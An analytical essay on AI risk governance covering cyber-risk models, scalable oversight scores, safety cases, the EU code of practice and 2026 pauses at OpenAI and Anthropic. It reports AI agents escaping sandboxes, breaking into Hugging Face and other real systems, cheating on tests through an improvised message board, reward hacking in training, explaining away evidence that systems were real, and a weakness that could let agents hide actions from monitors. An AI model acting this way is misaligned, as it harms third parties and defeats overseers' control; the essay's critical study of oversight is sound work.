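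In December 2025 a SaferAI team published nine quantitative models of cyberattacks that use AI. The team split each kind of attack into steps, then asked human experts and AI systems playing experts how an AI model's test scores would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It combined the answers by running many simulations.

Some invented figures show the basic calculation. Without AI, 100 groups each make two attacks a year and succeed 5 per cent of the time, so 10 attacks succeed. If AI raises the number of groups to 150 and doubles both the attacks per group and the success rate, 60 attacks succeed. If each successful attack does $1 million of damage, annual damage rises from $10 million to $60 million. But if each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

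Cyberattacks are a good place to start, unlike extinction, because they happen often enough to compare forecasts with events. Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked with Bostrom on collider risk, wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of a very powerful AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, who supposedly set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

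Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a step towards such a figure in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated control as a contest between a weaker AI overseer and a stronger AI system, rated each as chess players are rated, and measured how models of different abilities did in four games. When the system was 400 points ahead, a gap at which the stronger chess player would score about 10 points out of 11, the overseers won 52 per cent of the time in a debating game. In the other three games, including one about finding hidden flaws in computer code, they won between 9 and 14 per cent of the time.

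These results are a good reason to doubt that weaker systems can reliably supervise much stronger ones. They don't give the probability of catastrophe, because that also depends on whether the stronger system tries to escape, what else restrains it, and whether the games resemble real escape attempts. Tegmark puts that probability above 90 per cent for the current race, an estimate many other experts would reject. Companies that calculated the constant separately might get very different answers, as the teams that assessed the ammonia store did, but they would at least have to publish assumptions that others could challenge.

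### Safety cases and their failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil operators produce safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators have to convince a regulator that they have found and controlled the main hazards, not just that they have the required equipment.

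*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The first argument is the easiest to support today, but it depends on evaluations that may miss what a model can do, and it will stop working as models improve.

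Anthropic's current policy moves in this direction by replacing detailed lists of future safeguards, which the company found too rigid, with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. Developers can adapt an argument to a new danger more easily than a list. But anyone can check whether a company has installed a listed safeguard, whereas judging an argument takes expertise and independence. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says that third parties should ultimately decide.

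The worst known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, but it underestimated this danger. In his official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The work had become a paperwork exercise, and they had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved.

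Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argues that the format encourages such mistakes because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence to the contrary. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead. An AI company could follow her advice by paying a separate team to attack its safety case, much as Ord and his co-authors recommended for physicists. The company would also need to let that team's findings delay a launch.

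### The European code of practice

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

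For each of these, a company must define in advance when the risk would be acceptable, normally by setting measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors and for safeguards that stop working. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

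This is a stronger decision rule than the one in Anthropic's current policy, because the duty still applies when a rival is careless. From August 2026, the AI Act also lets the European Commission fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks its own voluntary framework usually risks only its reputation.

The code still lets companies define their tiers by capability, without estimating a probability, and each company proposes its own limits. European officials can challenge a limit that seems too lax, but the code doesn't specify how much risk of a catastrophe is too much.

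## How AI developers acted when their risk limits were reached

The fourth premise of the case for proceeding is that safeguards keep the risk below the limit, and that work stops if they can't. Until recently, people could test this premise for AI mainly by reading developers' promises. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into real companies' computer systems, one OpenAI model crossed a published danger threshold, and both companies repeatedly halted parts of their work.

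### The breach of Hugging Face

To measure how much a model could help an attacker, developers test it with some of its usual safeguards switched off. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the sandbox during one such test at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a main cause was the agents' attempt to cheat by finding answers to problems they couldn't solve. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

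The company had about six weeks' warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board of this kind and get onto the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team began responding to an outage that agents had caused. The team closed some of the agents' routes and wiped the board, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents had been doing. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

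OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The people who restarted OpenAI's tests never received the warning in a form they understood, whereas NASA's engineers had at least examined the damage to the Shuttle's seals before they accepted it.

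OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, but it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, one level lower. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, so a rule requiring safeguards before release would not have restrained it.

OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and might have prevented the breach, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That check was biased in the monitor's favour, because OpenAI chose the monitor after studying the accident.

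OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but excludes OpenAI's best chances to prevent the attack, which came with the warning in May and the start of the security team's response on 5 July.

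### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The framework worked as it is supposed to, because a test result led to the pause before the model had caused any known harm.

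OpenAI described a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release, although at first only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

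OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt at the Critical level until it knew what safeguards were needed, but it paused only some of its training. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and the large one restarted four days before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed. By then the company was satisfied with its safeguards, so the declaration did not lead to another halt. OpenAI could fairly reply that it is better to prepare safeguards while a threshold is in doubt than to wait until a model has certainly crossed it, but the strength of that reply depends on the evidence that the safeguards work.

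The evidence included a test of whether users could trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of their requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If attempts were independent, a user who tried five times would have a 36 per cent chance of getting past the model at least once, though other safeguards might still stop the attack.

OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but even if a model made no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, and developers run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times. A model may also behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

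OpenAI had said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI itself decided to release the model and when to widen access. In August it planned to stop supplying models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. In December, the Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that Grok Build would keep its access and get Astra too, under stronger protections.

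### OpenAI's second pause

In September another research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. The pause therefore began on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under new security rules.

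The company did better this time in that a monitor caught the model. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* gives a different reason for the pause, reporting that OpenAI stopped training hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites during the summer. Both accounts could be right if the pause began with the configuration error and OpenAI announced it after the disclosure about the agents.

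Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut its research models off from the internet. Like the experiments that exposed mice to recombinant bacteria, this test could produce evidence against the people running it, and it did. It also suggests that some of the same weaknesses existed in August, when OpenAI judged its defences strong enough to restart the large run.

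OpenAI published its evidence in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training, so outsiders could not challenge the evidence beforehand. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported new weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

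### Breaches that Anthropic hadn't noticed

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records, and on 30 July it reported that its Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

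An outside company had built the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records. A research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, that model usually carried on.

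Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests and missed a fourth breach, from January. The company found it in August while gathering files for METR. It then searched 481 million records and found no other breach as serious.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before and had described them when it released earlier models. Its tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The assessors had therefore identified the hazard but underestimated it, so the second premise failed more than the first.

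Anthropic had also misjudged the cause of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then ran the model again. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

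One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's faulty reasoning that nothing was real. This resembles a common-cause failure in a reactor, since the same reasoning overcame both the model's own restraint and the monitor. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

### Anthropic's halts before and after the discovery

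Anthropic had stopped some work before it knew about any of these breaches. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic noticed a model learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises that had taught the model to do this. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than anyone could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises in use and fixed those exercises before using them again.

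These halts are good evidence for the fourth premise, because monitoring prompted them rather than complaints from outside victims. However, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty exercises in use for longer. These dismissals resemble the normalization of deviance at NASA more closely than anything in OpenAI's account does.

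Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises to see their effect. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. The experiment makes it more plausible that the April freeze reduced the danger, though Anthropic designed the simulations and judged the results.

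After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the training. It had improved its sandboxes, added a monitor that could block an escape, and asked its outside testers to check that each sandbox was sealed. Some exercises remained suspended until staff could review them.

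### Risk ratings that stayed low

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering the months up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose, but neither rating went above "low".

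The weapons rating changed after the discovery that a safeguard had been off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block dangerous biological questions had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added danger may have been modest. But any risk assessment during those eleven months that assumed the filters covered every conversation would have been wrong, however good the filters were.

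The breaches don't show that the "low" rating was wrong, because it refers to the risk of catastrophe and no catastrophe happened. But almost nothing short of a catastrophe could show that it was wrong. Campos had made the same complaint about the word "unlikely". If Anthropic had raised a numerical estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, readers could at least have asked whether the new figure was still acceptable.

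### Accidents, forecasts and restarts

| Halt in 2026 | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of cheating in training | Three days of training discarded | Brief | Anthropic changed the exercises |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty exercises outpacing checks | Changes to training exercises | About a month | Staff fixed and approved the exercises again |
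| OpenAI, after the July breach | The breach of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI added stronger isolation and more monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The breach and Astra's test results | The largest planned run and some work on Astra | Large run until 28 August | OpenAI met its new security rules |
| Anthropic, August | Breaches during tests | Outside tests and risky training exercises | Several weeks | Anthropic added monitors and new rules for testers |
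| OpenAI, September | A model reaching the internet | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI attacked its own defences and repaired them |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for its next model | Initial training of that model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

These halts required large enough sacrifices to suggest that the companies take their limits seriously. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new features. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

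However, four of the seven halts came at least partly in response to breaches or escapes, and only OpenAI's August halt involved a threshold in a published framework. In every case, the company that stopped the work also decided when to restart it and stood to gain from restarting. The public knows about these halts mainly because the companies announced them, so there is no way to count the proposed halts that were rejected.

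Stopping after an accident can be good risk management, as it is in aviation, if people can repair the damage and learn from it. They could do both after the July breaches. But the case for proceeding with much more powerful systems depends on developers stopping before the first irreversible failure. Events in February, April and August offer some evidence that they would, though several failures went unnoticed for months.

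### A delay that outsiders can't check

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which is the clearest exception to the pattern of stopping after accidents. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better evidence that it would behave as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

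A critic at the blog Tech Trenches asks in *Same Song, New Ticker* how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see the training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products during the pause, including two new models on 9 November. The critic concedes that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but only Anthropic can say whether the work done in that time is good enough to end the delay.

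Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge from outside. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had gone public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay. The same critic notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the pause, though it suggests they didn't consider six weeks a serious loss.

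### Taking the decision away from developers

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, each addressing a weakness in the record of 2026. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises the principles.

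He wants companies to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Such a rule would have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. He also wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, with the power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk. A company would then no longer decide alone whether to resume work it profits from. Regulators could also stop training or release when a model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

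Another of his principles is that independent evaluators should work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board and told the people who could stop the tests. Evaluators could also confirm that an announced pause was real. The agreement METR signed with Anthropic after the breaches is a step in this direction. It lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. But the agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and doesn't give METR the power to halt anything. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may also hesitate to embarrass it.

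Amodei's remaining principle is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. He compares it to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Anthropic took about three months to notice the April breach, seven to notice the January breach and eleven to notice the missing filters, all far longer than 14 days. A 90-day wait might have been just long enough to catch the April breach. People might find problems sooner if they spent the waiting period looking for them, which is a reason to require particular tests as well as a number of days.

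Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Amodei would keep existing liability law, so a company that followed every safety rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Without that liability, a company could treat official approval as permission to stop looking for hazards.

OpenAI has since built part of such a system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that can halt any research task within 35 seconds. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If the service fails, frontier models in research stop working until it recovers, so an attacker can't keep them running by switching it off. The service would have been valuable in July, when nobody at OpenAI connected the warnings in time. It makes stopping faster,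 but someone still has to decide to stop and later judge whether it is safe to continue.

### Objections from both sides

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes videos with AI, opposes the legal speed limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that Amodei worries a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Unchecked officials and rules written by large companies are real dangers with any licensing system. But Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would put few direct burdens on a small company. The concern about officials is a reason to publish the criteria and allow appeals, but not a reason to trust developers to judge themselves.

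Competitors may not slow down when one developer does. According to the same article, Google released four frontier models between the middle of October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back its next one. Amodei sees the disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for a law, but under Anthropic's current safety policy it is a reason the company may decide not to pause.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is asking for too little. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, and says they have taken more interest in a practice after job candidates gave it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, competitors who match Anthropic's standards will still be unsafe, and Anthropic's efforts to stay near the front of the field will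 have encouraged them to develop AI faster.
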